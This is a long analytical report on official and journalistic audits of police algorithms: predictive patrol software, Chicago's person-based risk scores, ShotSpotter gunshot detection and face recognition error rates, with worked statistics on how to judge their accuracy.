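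After excluding empty cars, the inspectors counted about 4.6 hours of officer time per zone each day. Officers spent the largest share of that time answering calls, which they would have done anyway. They spent about half an hour on work they started themselves, such as stops and extra patrols.

Violent crime in the zones fell by 5 per cent from 2017 to 2018, compared with 4 per cent elsewhere in the same areas. The quarterly figures show no clear link with patrol time. In the first quarter of 2018, patrol time was 23 per cent higher than a year earlier and crime was 2 per cent lower. In the last quarter, patrol time was 17 per cent lower and crime was 9 per cent lower. Police had also chosen the zones for their high gun crime, and places picked when crime is unusually high tend to improve somewhat even without intervention.

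The only earlier evaluations the inspectors knew of came from Justice & Security Strategies. The firm credited LASER with cutting homicides in Newton from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. It reported that violent crime fell significantly there but not in 18 comparison areas, which is some evidence in the programme's favour. But the firm had helped design LASER and received about $413,000 from its federal grants. The inspectors also knew of no similar study of the areas that adopted the programme later.

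The inspectors had two logs of PredPol patrol time to choose from. One relied on officers to enter a code when they arrived at a forecast box and clear it when they left. The other, run by PredPol, used satellite tracking. In Devonshire, the officers' codes gave about four times as many hours as the trackers. In Harbor, officers entered nine hours for the whole year, while the trackers recorded 373. The officers' codes therefore showed 431 times as much PredPol patrol in Devonshire as in Harbor, while the trackers showed 2.4 times as much. An analyst testing whether areas with more patrol had less car crime could get very different answers depending on the log.

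The tracking data also had faults. In January 2019 it showed 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes, totalling about 1,293 hours. That is roughly two hours a day for all the boxes in each of the city's 21 areas combined. The most visited box, with 458 visits, contained a police building, as did another with 189. These two boxes accounted for 30 per cent of all visits longer than an hour. The trackers also showed five visits of more than ten hours, but according to activity logs the officers were elsewhere, answering calls. The inspectors never found out why the two records disagreed.

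Citywide, patrol time in the boxes rose by 41 per cent from 2017 to 2018, according to the officers' codes, and vehicle crime fell by 3 per cent. Some of that increase in patrol time could be because more officers remembered to enter the code. Even with better logs, the inspectors would have had no comparison group, because every area had access to the software. Vehicle crime also rises and falls for many other reasons. Because the inspectors could not tell what would have happened without PredPol, they warned against drawing strong conclusions from the figures in either direction.

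The inspectors did find some reassurance for residents, since most visits were very short and the busiest boxes were in shopping areas or at police buildings, not on residential streets. To judge whether PredPol worked, the inspectors relied on the 2015 trial and repeated its 7.4 per cent reduction in crime without mentioning that two of the authors had founded the company. Graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles, raised that conflict of interest with the commission a few weeks later, according to Courthouse News.

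### Chicago's 399,412 scores

Chicago's inspectors had stronger legal powers. *An Ordinance in Relation to Police Oversight* (City of Chicago, 2016) created a deputy inspector general for public safety with full access to any information that the police department or another city agency holds or controls. Anyone who wilfully obstructs a review can be fined up to $5,000, jailed for up to six months, or both.

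The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) examined the last two of six versions of the city's person-based tool. Version 5 was the final Strategic Subject List. Version 6, which the department launched in January 2019 as the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, put people into tiers instead of giving them a score. Both were supposed to forecast people's involvement in shootings over the next 18 months.

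The first version had produced a list of 426 names. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, because the model now covered everyone police had arrested in the four years before the calculation. An arrest for speeding could be enough. Being shot raised the score of someone with an arrest record, but people who had been shot and never arrested got no score, because the department tracked individuals by a number it assigned when it arrested and fingerprinted them. The tool was meant partly to protect likely victims, yet it left out some of the people who might have been best suited to an offer of help.

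The department also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so someone first arrested in 2017 had no score, and someone who had stayed out of trouble kept their old one. Each score covered the following 18 months, which means the forecasts expired in about February 2018. For the next eleven months, officers who looked someone up saw a prediction for a period that had already ended.

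An arrest raised a person's score even if prosecutors dropped the case or a jury acquitted. A high score could lead to a Custom Notification visit, and under department rules anyone who had received one could face harsher charges at their next arrest. Someone could therefore be worse off because of an offence that no court had found they committed. The inspectors asked the department to treat arrests with and without a conviction differently, but did not argue that police should ignore arrests. They accepted that waiting for verdicts would delay the scores, and they took no position on whether an arrest predicts violence.

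The data also contained obvious errors, including missing ages, crimes dated after the person's death, and people with more weapons offences in the past four years than in the past ten. These errors affected only a small percentage of people, but a missing age could matter a lot because the model gave younger people higher scores.

The advisory calls the scores "unreliable". In a footnote, the inspectors explain that they mean the scores were not an adequate basis for police work, and are not using the word in its statistical sense. They did not check how many high scorers were later shot. Their finding is about old and faulty data, and it would stand even if the model had been quite good.

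### Where the scores went

Several police staff, including a bureau chief, told the inspectors that the models existed only to choose people for Custom Notifications. The department's written orders contradicted this. One order allowed commanders to use the score as one of ten possible criteria for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. The department also described the scores as part of its strategy against gangs. From March 2015, officers wrote people's scores in arrest reports.

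Senior technical staff also told the inspectors that no outside agency had access to the scores. The inspectors found that three did:

- The Cook County sheriff had signed a data-sharing agreement in July 2015 and used the scores in two anti-violence programmes, one of them a voluntary scheme for people in custody.
- The mayor's office received daily emails about shootings, which sometimes mentioned whether the victim or the attacker had a score.
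- County prosecutors sometimes received records that included defendants' scores or tiers.

Any other agency with access to arrest reports could also see the scores in them. Nothing in the advisory suggests that the staff were lying. They may well not have known, since nobody monitored who used the scores or gave the outside agencies any instructions. The inspectors found out by reading the emails and arrest reports and by asking the sheriff's staff, so the discovery depended on access to the department's ordinary paperwork. A researcher with only the formula and the whole file of scores would have had no reason to suspect it.

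New uses of the scores changed the possible consequences of a mistake. A high score in an arrest report might reflect that the arrested man had previously been shot, and a prosecutor could not tell this from the number.

Police also misunderstood what a score meant. About 16 per cent of the people scored under version 5 were confirmed gang members, but one district commander said that about 95 per cent were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said that everyone with a score was in a gang. The commander's inclusion of associates may explain part of his or her error, but hardly most of it. The only training material for commanders dated from version 3 and described an input that the model no longer used. Two commanders told the inspectors they knew of no formal training. Yet every sworn officer, whatever their job, could look up anyone's score.

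### An algorithm the police did not hold

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built all six versions and calculated the scores. The police removed names from their records before sending them to the institute, then matched the results it returned to names. The department could not produce the scores itself, which may help explain why the scores went so long without an update, although the inspectors do not make that connection.

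Chicago ran the tool from 2012 to 2019 without a copy of its algorithm. The department still had not received one in August 2019, when it said it would end the programme. In late November, about three weeks after the programme closed, the department told the inspectors that it expected the algorithm the following week. Federal grants worth $3.8 million had paid for the work, and as late as January 2019 the department had no plan for continuing once the money and the partnership ended.

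This also limited the inspectors, because their right of access covers what the city holds or controls, and the institute is not a city agency. They interviewed one of its researchers, Miles Wernick, and the department gave them the documents they requested. But an ordinance that gives inspectors access to every police file does not necessarily cover a developer's computer. A city that wants its inspectors to test a model probably has to put that right into the contract.

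The department had hired RAND to evaluate versions 1, 5 and 6, but the inspectors found that neither RAND nor the department had evaluated versions 2 to 5. This weakens the department's claim, in its 2016 reply to RAND, that version 5 was more than three times as accurate, since the figure did not come from an evaluation by either of them.

### Findings without enforcement

Both reviews acknowledged that the departments had cooperated. In Los Angeles, the inspectors described police managers as very open and receptive. The managers explained that headquarters had offered LASER and PredPol to the areas as parts of a toolkit that each area could adapt. Police chief Michel Moore welcomed the review but defended the general approach, telling the commission that "data-driven strategies improve policing", as MyNewsLA reported. He said he had suspended the Chronic Offender Program because its inconsistencies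 and the concerns of civil rights groups were damaging public trust.

The Los Angeles inspectors showed that nobody could measure PredPol's benefit, but they could only recommend changes, so the chief did not have to stop using it. The commission can also order the inspectors not to start an investigation, or to drop one. At a meeting in April 2019, commissioner Dale Bonner asked why the department would not pause its place-based tools until it had finished revising them. Chief Moore replied that giving up PredPol completely would put officers at a disadvantage.

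In Chicago, the police have 60 days to answer the inspectors' recommendations in writing, and they may reject them if they give a reason. Three city council members can have the head of the department called to a hearing about the answer. The ordinance penalises obstruction, but not ignoring a recommendation. The police agreed to remove the scores from their systems and accepted that any future model should have a clearly defined purpose. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, the police did not respond on data quality, training, outside access, evaluation or long-term planning. Court rules on preserving evidence also made the scores harder to remove, because the department could not alter some of the records. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *First Quarter Report 2020* (2020) notes that police directives still referred to the scores on 15 April 2020, more than five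 months after the programme ended.

Neither office could establish whether the tools had reduced crime. The inspectors arrived years after the programmes began, too late to randomise them. The Los Angeles list might have offered a substitute, since the twelfth and thirteenth people in an area's ranking should be much alike, but only the twelfth would be on the list. Comparing many such pairs would give a fair estimate of how being listed affected people. But this works only if points decide who is listed, and if the records show when each person joined and what police then did. In Los Angeles, many areas chose people by referral, and the database marked people as active or inactive with an undated tick box. Several of the inspectors' recommendations, such as recording why and when each person was added, would have made such an evaluation possible for a future programme.

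Alert tools are easier to audit because an inspector can check each alert separately. The Los Angeles office examined two months of use for its *Review of Los Angeles Police Department Automatic License Plate Reader System* (2026) and checked whether the system affected the recovery of stolen vehicles.

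## Tests of gunshot detectors and face recognition

Officials in Chicago and New York reviewed police responses to alerts from the gunshot detector ShotSpotter. In both cities, officers found evidence of gun crime after only a small share of alerts. Critics have treated the rest as false alarms, while the vendor, SoundThinking, says real gunfire often leaves no evidence for police to find.

### From a bang to a patrol car

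Sound travels about 340 metres in a second. If one microphone picks up a bang half a second before another, the source is about 170 metres closer to the first. The possible locations form a curve on the map. A third microphone gives another curve, and the source lies where they cross. An echo that shifts the timing by a tenth of a second changes the calculated difference in distance by 34 metres, and New York's contract requires locations to be accurate to within 25 metres.

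Software discards sounds that are clearly not gunfire and sends the rest to a review centre. An employee there listens to the recording, looks at the waveform, and confirms or changes the software's classification, ideally within a minute of the sound. According to a confidential 19-page guide described by the Associated Press, reviewers should consider whether the sound has the cadence of gunfire and whether the waveform looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". The company says human review makes the system more accurate, but the reviewer works from the same recording as the software, so both could misclassify a firework that sounds just like a pistol.

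In Chicago, a police analyst passed the alert to the city's dispatchers, who gave it the same priority as a gun crime in progress. Officers then searched the area for victims, shell casings and witnesses. In New York in June 2023, an alert took 43 seconds on average to reach the police, who took another 50 seconds to send a car and three minutes to arrive.

### What officers found

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covered every alert that led to a dispatch over 17 months. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (June 2024) sampled eight months.

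| | Chicago | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2020 to May 2021 | July and September 2022, January to June 2023 |
| What counted | Officers recorded a crime likely to involve a gun | Police found a gun, casings, video, a victim or a witness, made an arrest, or had an emergency call reporting a shooting |
| Result | 4,556 of 50,176 alerts (9.1%) | 8 to 20% of alerts, depending on the month |

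Chicago's measure of gun crime includes arrests for carrying a handgun illegally, which need not involve a shot. It leaves out 766 alerts that ended in a report of damage to a car or other property, though some of that damage may have been caused by bullets. Officers recorded no outcome for 17 per cent of alerts, and excluding those raises the share with evidence of gun crime to 10.9 per cent. None of these choices changes the overall finding.

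The New York auditors used their judgement to choose which months to examine, so the results may not hold for other months. In June 2023, police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13 per cent), classed 47 as unfounded (5 per cent), and could not confirm the other 771. Officers spent about 427 hours at the scenes of unfounded and unconfirmed alerts, or twice that if two officers went to each one.

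### Unconfirmed and false

SoundThinking (2024) replied to the New York audit that "the absence of evidence of a shooting isn’t evidence of absence". Revolvers do not eject their casings, people who fire from a car may drive off with the casings, and witnesses often refuse to talk. The company attached recordings of what it considers obvious gunfire from incidents that police never confirmed. The New York police added that detectives sometimes confirm a shooting later, but the department does not track how often.

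This objection is valid but incomplete. An invented example can separate several quantities that people in the dispute often confuse. Suppose that in one month a city has 100 outdoor shootings and 10,000 other loud bangs. Its detector sends alerts for 90 of the shootings and 300 of the other bangs.

- The share of shootings detected is 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of other bangs that set off an alert, 300 out of 10,000, or 3 per cent.
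- The share of alerts that are real is 90 out of 390, or 23 per cent.
- If officers find evidence at half of the real shootings, they confirm 45 of 390 alerts, or 11.5 per cent.

Suppose another city's detector also sends 390 alerts, all of them real, but officers find evidence at only 45 scenes. The confirmation rate is again 11.5 per cent. This rate equals the share of alerts that are real multiplied by the chance that officers find evidence of a real shooting. Neither audit measured that chance. If officers in New York found evidence of half the real shootings, about 26 per cent of the June 2023 alerts were real. If they found evidence of one in seven, about 91 per cent were real. Assuming the police classifications are correct, the records only show that the true share was between 13 and 95 per cent.

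SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* treats an alert as digital evidence that gunfire occurred. If an alert counted as proof of gunfire, no alert could be false. The recordings contain useful evidence, but someone other than the vendor would have to judge them.

### Where the 97 per cent comes from

SoundThinking says that ShotSpotter is 97 per cent accurate and that 0.5 per cent of its alerts are false. It cites an audit it commissioned from Edgeworth Economics, *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which puts false alerts at 0.36 per cent. Edgeworth relied on the errors that police forces had reported to SoundThinking and on the company's own ruling on each report, so an alert counts as correct unless the police report an error and the company agrees. Most of New York's 771 unconfirmed alerts would presumably count as correct.

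Edgeworth tested whether it mattered that some police forces report more errors than others. Leaving out the forces that reported the fewest lowered the accuracy figure by less than one percentage point. This is some evidence that differences between forces matter little, but the figure would still be too high if nearly all forces report few of the errors. An officer who finds an empty street usually can't tell whether there was a shot, and so often has nothing definite to report. In New York, police classed 5 per cent of the June 2023 alerts as unfounded, about 14 times Edgeworth's average. One month in one city cannot disprove a national average, but the gap suggests that complaints to the vendor are a poor way to count false alarms. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) also concluded that the company's methods for these figures lacked a reasonable level of scientific rigour.

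New York's contract has its own measure, with a target of 90 per cent:

performance = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alarms count as successes in this formula. In February 2022, Manhattan had 105 alerts, 25 missed shootings and 5 wrongly dismissed ones, so it scored 105/135, or 78 per cent. Another 165 alerts would have raised the score to 270/300, or 90 per cent, and met the target, even if all of them had been false alarms. Nothing in the audit suggests that the company inflated its alerts, but the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* later criticised the contract for rewarding over-reporting. July 2022 had the lowest contract score in the auditors' sample year but the highest confirmation rate of the eight months they checked.

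The formula also counts every alert, confirmed or not, but counts a missed shooting only if it was confirmed. In 2022, Manhattan had 1,518 alerts and 213 known shootings that produced no alert, which gives a score of 88 per cent. If police there confirmed between 8 and 20 per cent of alerts, as in the citywide sample, the system detected only about 36 to 59 per cent of confirmed shootings. Manhattan was the system's worst borough, and its confirmation rate may have been different. The true share of all gunfire detected could be higher or lower, since nobody knows about shots that the system missed and no one reported.

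The vendor's case rests partly on the claim that much gunfire goes unreported. Edgeworth and SoundThinking both cite a 2016 Brookings Institution study, which found that only about 12 per cent of gunfire incidents in Washington, DC, led to a 911 call. But the study used ShotSpotter's detections to count the gunfire, so if many of them were false, the 12 per cent figure is probably too low. Of New York's 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, 89 had a matching 911 call. The share for all gunfire is probably lower, because a call was one of the things that could confirm a shooting.

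Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. A city could fire live rounds at known times and places to measure detection, and ask outside experts to classify a random sample of recordings without knowing how the company had classified them. It could also compare confirmation rates for alerts and for 911 calls about gunfire. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation* notes that data from Fayetteville, North Carolina, did not allow this comparison. The evaluation found that alerts without a 911 call led police to less evidence and fewer victims, particularly when the system had detected only a few rounds. It suggested giving single-shot alerts a lower priority when there is no 911 call.

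### Faster to gunfire, slower to other calls

SoundThinking would rather have auditors measure response times and lives saved. In New York, police reached the scene of an alert 98 seconds faster than they reached outdoor gunfire reported by phone. The gap was five minutes in publicly available figures, but those compared alerts with all critical 911 calls, including burglaries. The 98 seconds may understate the time saved, since a witness can take minutes to decide to call.

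Answering gunshot alerts can take officers away from 911 calls. Chicago installed ShotSpotter in 12 of its 22 police districts at different times, so Topper and Ferrazares (2023), in *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times*, compared changes in response times in districts that had just received it with changes in districts that had not. With ShotSpotter, police took about a minute longer to dispatch an officer to the most urgent 911 calls and nearly two minutes longer to arrive. Arrests on those calls became 8 to 9 per cent less likely. The delays were worse on days with fewer officers and at times of day with more alerts, as one would expect if alerts were taking up officers' time.

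These figures come from a draft of the study that the *Journal of Human Resources* published in July 2026 as *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*. Arrival times were missing for about 45 per cent of calls, so the dispatch result is more reliable than the arrival result. Chicago also opened new police analysis centres around the time it installed the sensors, which makes their effects harder to separate. The draft also reports tentative signs of a benefit from the system, with fewer gun-related 911 calls ending with an injured victim.

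After Chicago switched the system off in 2024, violent crime fell by 11.3 per cent and homicide by 32.1 per cent in police beats that had had sensors, according to UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*. The falls were almost the same in crime hot spots, so the figures are better evidence that violence did not surge than that removing the sensors helped. The project also linked the shutdown to a 4.2-minute improvement in police response times. Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026) reports that some city council members attacked the project's methods. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* objects that about two minutes of the improvement also occurred in beats that had never had sensors. That would leave roughly two minutes, close to the delay that Topper and Ferrazares found when the system was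 introduced. The company argues that other flaws in the comparison account for the rest.

Criminologist Eric Piza studied ShotSpotter in Kansas City and Chicago and found that it improved police procedures. But Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire but doesn’t reduce crime* reports that gun violence did not fall in either city and police did not solve more shootings. Cities still buy the technology, and Phoenix renewed a $6 million contract in December 2026 despite limited data that it is effective, according to *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026).

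### Thresholds in face recognition

Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and gives every pair of faces a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and the software reports any pair that scores above it. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

The false match rate is the chance that photographs of two different people score above the threshold. A rate of 1 in 100,000 sounds tiny. But if police compare one suspect's photograph with a million stored faces, they should expect

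1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

false candidates. Even if the suspect is in the database and the software finds him, he is one of about eleven names. If he is not in it, all ten or so are innocent. With a watchlist of 1,000 faces, the same software would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 100. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the size of the database and the number of searches.

In a 2023 study, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the crowd-scanning face recognition software of the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Volunteers walked past the cameras during real deployments. At a match threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89 per cent of the volunteers on its watchlist. With 10,000 faces on the list, it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000, which implies a false match rate of around 1 in 60 million per comparison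 of two faces. NPL found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups at that threshold, but at lower thresholds the software falsely matched Black people more often.

British police also search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs, for faces from sources such as shop cameras. The Home Office published NPL's tests of that search in December 2025. They measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database still returned a candidate. At one of the lower thresholds, the results were:

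| Person in the photograph | Searches with a false candidate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

In 10,000 such searches for each group, about 4 would return a false candidate for white people and 550 for Black people. Among Black people, the rate also differed 25-fold between men and women, so an auditor who checked only ethnic group, or only sex, would have missed the worst error rates.

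Police leaders had known about the bias since September 2024, according to documents that the Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported on in December 2025. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold to reduce the bias, but reversed the change a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned any possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. This made investigators' work harder, but the figure does not show how many of the lost matches were correct. In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm without significant bias and would test it early in 2026.

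### From the test to the street

A test with volunteers includes many people on the watchlist, while an ordinary crowd includes very few. Suppose 60,000 people walk past a camera with the error rates NPL measured, and ten of them are on a 10,000-face watchlist. The system should flag about nine of the ten, along with about ten people who are not on the list. More than half of its alerts would be wrong, even though its error rates are the same as in the test.

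Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials, which used older software, and published their findings in 2019. The system produced 42 matches. Operators rejected 16, which removed many errors, but 14 of the 22 people officers stopped had still been misidentified. Officers lost the other four people in the crowd. Fussey and Murray described officers as presuming they should intervene once the system had flagged someone.

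Human checks on face recognition are weaker than they appear because the software selects people who resemble the person in the image. When it selects the wrong person, an officer or witness has to compare a blurred image with one of the most similar faces out of millions, and may well confirm the match. Several people in the United States have sued after arrests that began with such mistakes.

A gunshot alert affects officers' judgement differently, because it identifies a place rather than a person. Chicago's rules warn officers that a gunman may still be there. The warning is sensible for their safety, but it also makes them expect a gun when they meet anyone nearby. The Chicago inspectors could match 1,056 alerts to at least one stop. Officers patted somebody down after 825 of those alerts and recovered a gun after 152. In one case, officers stopped a man who walked out from beside a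 building near an alert and arrested him for possessing crack cocaine.

Alerts can also influence stops long after the sound that triggered them. The inspectors read 72 reports of stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match an alert by number. In ten of them, officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or for what they did during it. In one case, a man swore at passing officers and had something heavy in his hoodie pocket. The officers cited the many alerts nearby as a reason to think it was a gun, searched him and found no weapon. Unconfirmed alerts add to an area's reputation for frequent alerts just as confirmed ones do, and only districts with sensors can get that reputation.

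## Audits by journalists and researchers without the owner's permission

In December 2021 two news outlets, The Markup and Gizmodo, published the first independent comparison of PredPol's forecasts with the neighbourhoods they covered. The company had by then been sending forecasts to dozens of police forces for years. Academics had previously simulated the software from its published formula, and the Los Angeles inspectors had examined patrol time. The outlets analysed 5.9 million real forecasts, which they had only because the company had left them on a server that anyone could open.

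### Forecasts on an open server

The discovery was partly luck. The Markup's *Investigations and Tools* recounts how Gizmodo reporter Dhruv Mehrotra, who had long been curious about PredPol, searched for its name online and found a handful of LAPD records in a cloud storage folder. When he altered the web address, he found nearly eight million reports.

The files covered 70 jurisdictions and included some private security firms. One customer was forecasting oil theft in a Venezuelan oilfield, and another protests in Bahrain. The Markup narrowed the set to 38 US city and county forces with at least six months of forecasts. It checked when each force had used the software and dropped forecasts from outside those dates. The remaining forecasts ran from February 2018 to January 2021.

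The reporters matched each forecast to a census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, because that was the smallest unit with recent figures on race and income. They then took the 5 per cent of block groups with the most forecasts and the 5 per cent with the fewest, and compared each set to the whole jurisdiction.

| Group | Forces where its share of residents was above average in the most-targeted areas | Forces where it was above average in the least-targeted areas |
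|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Latino | 21 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| White | 8 of 38 | 28 of 38 |

For 27 of the forces, the most-targeted areas also had an above-average share of households earning less than $45,000 a year. Households earning more than $200,000 were over-represented in the most-targeted areas for only eight forces.

These counts show how many forces had the pattern, but not how large the gap was in each. On average, the Black share of residents was 28 per cent higher in the most-targeted areas, which would turn a share of 20 per cent into about 26 per cent. In Portage, Michigan, it was at least seven times the city's overall share. Across all block groups, the link between race and the number of forecasts was fairly weak. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical correlation was 0.16 for the Black share of residents and −0.26 for the white share.

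Ten jurisdictions did not follow the trend. In some, the boxes fell on shopping centre car parks or main roads, and the reporters' method attributed those forecasts to people living nearby. A block group is also much larger than a 500-foot box, so its residents may differ from the people inside the box. To check this, the reporters looked at individual blocks in 135 block groups whose population had barely changed since the 2010 census. In 89 of them, the most-targeted block had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the block group's median block. This suggests the main comparison understates the gap, although these block groups made up only 2 per cent of the data.

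### Would accurate forecasts look the same?

In The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that the reports "appeared to be generated by PredPol" but that the data was incomplete and erroneous. He did not explain what was missing, but he said that one force had doubled up some shifts and that files for at least 20 others contained forecasts made after their contracts had ended. The reporters had already found date problems at 20 forces and removed those forecasts, and they offered to let him check the dates. He offered them free use of the software on public crime data if they would report on that instead, and stopped answering when they declined.

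MacDonald's more substantial argument was that the software contains no information about who lives where. If an area got more boxes, he said, its residents had reported more crime. Singal makes a similar case against the study in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*. Black Americans are more often victims of crime, so even a perfectly accurate forecast would send more patrols to where they live.

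The Markup had pointed out that white victims are less likely to call the police, which would skew the reports. Singal's figures allow a rough comparison of the two effects. In national surveys covering 2006 to 2010, 54 per cent of Black victims of violent crime reported it, against 46 per cent of white victims. In 2008, Black people were about 2.2 times as likely to be victims of a completed violent crime. Police reports would therefore show a ratio of about

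2.2 × 54/46 = 2.6

Uneven reporting makes the gap look slightly larger than it is. But these figures are national averages for violence, and many police forces used PredPol for burglary and car crime. Reporting can also differ far more between districts of one city than these averages suggest, as the Bogotá survey showed.

Singal mainly criticizes the journalists for choosing not to test whether the forecasts were accurate. That is a little unfair, because they explain in their published methodology that they asked every force for logs of police visits to the boxes and received almost nothing. Without the logs, they could not tell whether a box had no crime because the forecast was bad or because a patrol had prevented it. But they could still have done a rough check wherever crime records were public. Deterrence would have lowered the hit rate, so the result would have been a minimum estimate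 of the forecasts' accuracy. In the Southwest trial in Los Angeles, the hit rate was only a little lower on days when officers had the map, so a rough check could have been informative.

The 2021 study shows who lived in the places where PredPol recommended patrols, but not whether crime there justified them. Residents may also disagree about whether extra patrols harm them. The Markup mostly quoted local activists who objected, but Singal cites a 2020 Gallup poll in which 81 per cent of Black Americans wanted police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did.

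The company already knew about such gaps. In 2018, researchers led by one of its founders calculated that PredPol would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. They also found an adjustment that evened out the patrols but made the predictions somewhat less accurate. MacDonald said the company did not adopt it because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. That choice is defensible, but the company made it for its customers without sending them the study.

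The files also showed that four police forces were using PredPol to forecast drug crime. A standard defence of the software, made by critics of the Oakland simulation, was that it does not do this. One of the four forces, in Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 drug-related forecasts. MacDonald said the company advises against such forecasts when it sets up a system but leaves the decision to the police. Piscataway's chief did not recall any such advice. Auditors would not have found this use by examining the formula or the LAPD, because individual customers chose their own settings.

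### Counting hits in Plainfield

Two years later, The Markup tested PredPol's forecasts against crimes in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. Plainfield's police force was the only one to have supplied more than a few days of logs showing officers' visits to forecast areas. *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that the reporters initially set the log aside because it showed so few visits that they assumed part of it was missing. The police then told them that the log was correct and that the force had rarely, if ever, used the software to direct patrols. PredPol made 23,760 forecasts for the city between 25 February and 18 December 2018. Officers entered the forecast area during the forecast shift in 129 cases, all by coincidence according to the police.

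Not everyone in the force agreed. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) quotes a Plainfield sergeant who said on the vendor's website that he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. He had retired, and the reporters could not reach him. The log fits his colleagues' account much better. Because patrols hardly ever reached the boxes, they could not have prevented many of the forecast crimes, which makes the hit rate unusually easy to interpret.

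The reporters counted a forecast as correct if police recorded a crime of the right type inside the box during the shift. Fewer than 100 forecasts were correct, a success rate below 0.5 per cent. The rate was 0.6 per cent for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1 per cent for burglary. The vendor did not respond to the findings.

Even a perfect forecaster would have had low success rates on this test. The software issued 5,722 forecasts of robbery or assault for boxes that police did not visit, and the city recorded only 139 such crimes. If each crime had fallen in one forecast box, the success rate would have been 139/5,722, or 2.4 per cent. Shifts overlapped, so two forecasts could match the same crime, but that raises the maximum only to about 5 per cent. For burglary, with 10,141 forecasts and 116 crimes, the maximum was between 1 and 2.3 per cent.

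A better test is to estimate how many crimes the same number of randomly placed boxes would have contained. The Markup wrote that PredPol did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map", but it didn't show a calculation for random placement. Its figures and the size of the city are enough for a rough estimate.

Plainfield covers almost six square miles. The reporters used boxes of 600 by 600 feet for matching, slightly larger than PredPol's own, to allow for imprecise addresses. About 462 boxes of that size would cover the city, so a random box has a 1 in 462 chance of containing the scene of any given crime. The study period lasted 297 days, or 7,128 hours, and each forecast covered a shift of 11.25 hours. The chance that a given crime falls in that shift is 11.25/7,128, or about 1 in 634. If crime were spread evenly over the city and the day, the expected number of robberies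 and assaults in random boxes would be

5,722 × 139 / (462 × 634) ≈ 2.7

The same calculation for burglary gives about 4.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Crimes recorded | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes in a matching box | 20 (14%) | 8 (7%) |
| Crimes expected in random boxes | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Ratio | 7.4 | 2.0 |

PredPol did far better than random boxes on robbery and assault. Its ratio of 7.4 is about twice the model's 3.5 in the Southwest trial, although the crimes and places differ too much for a close comparison. It is hard to tell whether the software did better than chance on burglary, since random boxes would catch eight or more burglaries about one time in twenty.

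But random boxes are a very weak baseline, because police already know that crime is concentrated in certain places. The Markup cites a Seattle study which found that half of all crime reported over 14 years happened on 4.5 per cent of blocks. A fixed list of those blocks would score 50/4.5, or about 11, on the same measure. Drawing up that list would require hindsight, and crime may be less concentrated in Plainfield than in Seattle. Still, a police force might easily get a ratio of 7.4 from an old map of its highest-crime streets. Nobody has published the test Plainfield needed, which is a comparison with such a map.

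The forecasts were also of little practical use to a patrol officer. About one in 180 boxes forecasting a robbery or assault had a matching crime during a shift of more than eleven hours. Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year of the software. The company told the police in Elgin, Illinois, a city about twice the size of Plainfield, that the software "may not be particularly effective in communities that have little crime."

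### Using a forecast to study the police

Researchers can also use a forecasting model to examine police work. Jany (2022), in *Researchers use AI to predict crime, biased policing in major U.S. cities*, reported on a University of Chicago team led by Ishanu Chattopadhyay that tried this with public records. The team built its own model and needed no cooperation from a vendor.

The team divided Chicago into squares about 1,000 feet across and counted the violent crimes, property crimes and arrests in each one every day. The software then tested whether events in one square helped to predict events in another some days later, and combined the useful links into a forecast for each square a week ahead. News coverage put its accuracy at roughly 90 per cent. This figure means that, given one square and day with a crime and one without, the software scored the first higher about nine times in ten.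 Software can do this and still produce many false alarms, and fewer than half of the crimes it forecast for Chicago took place.

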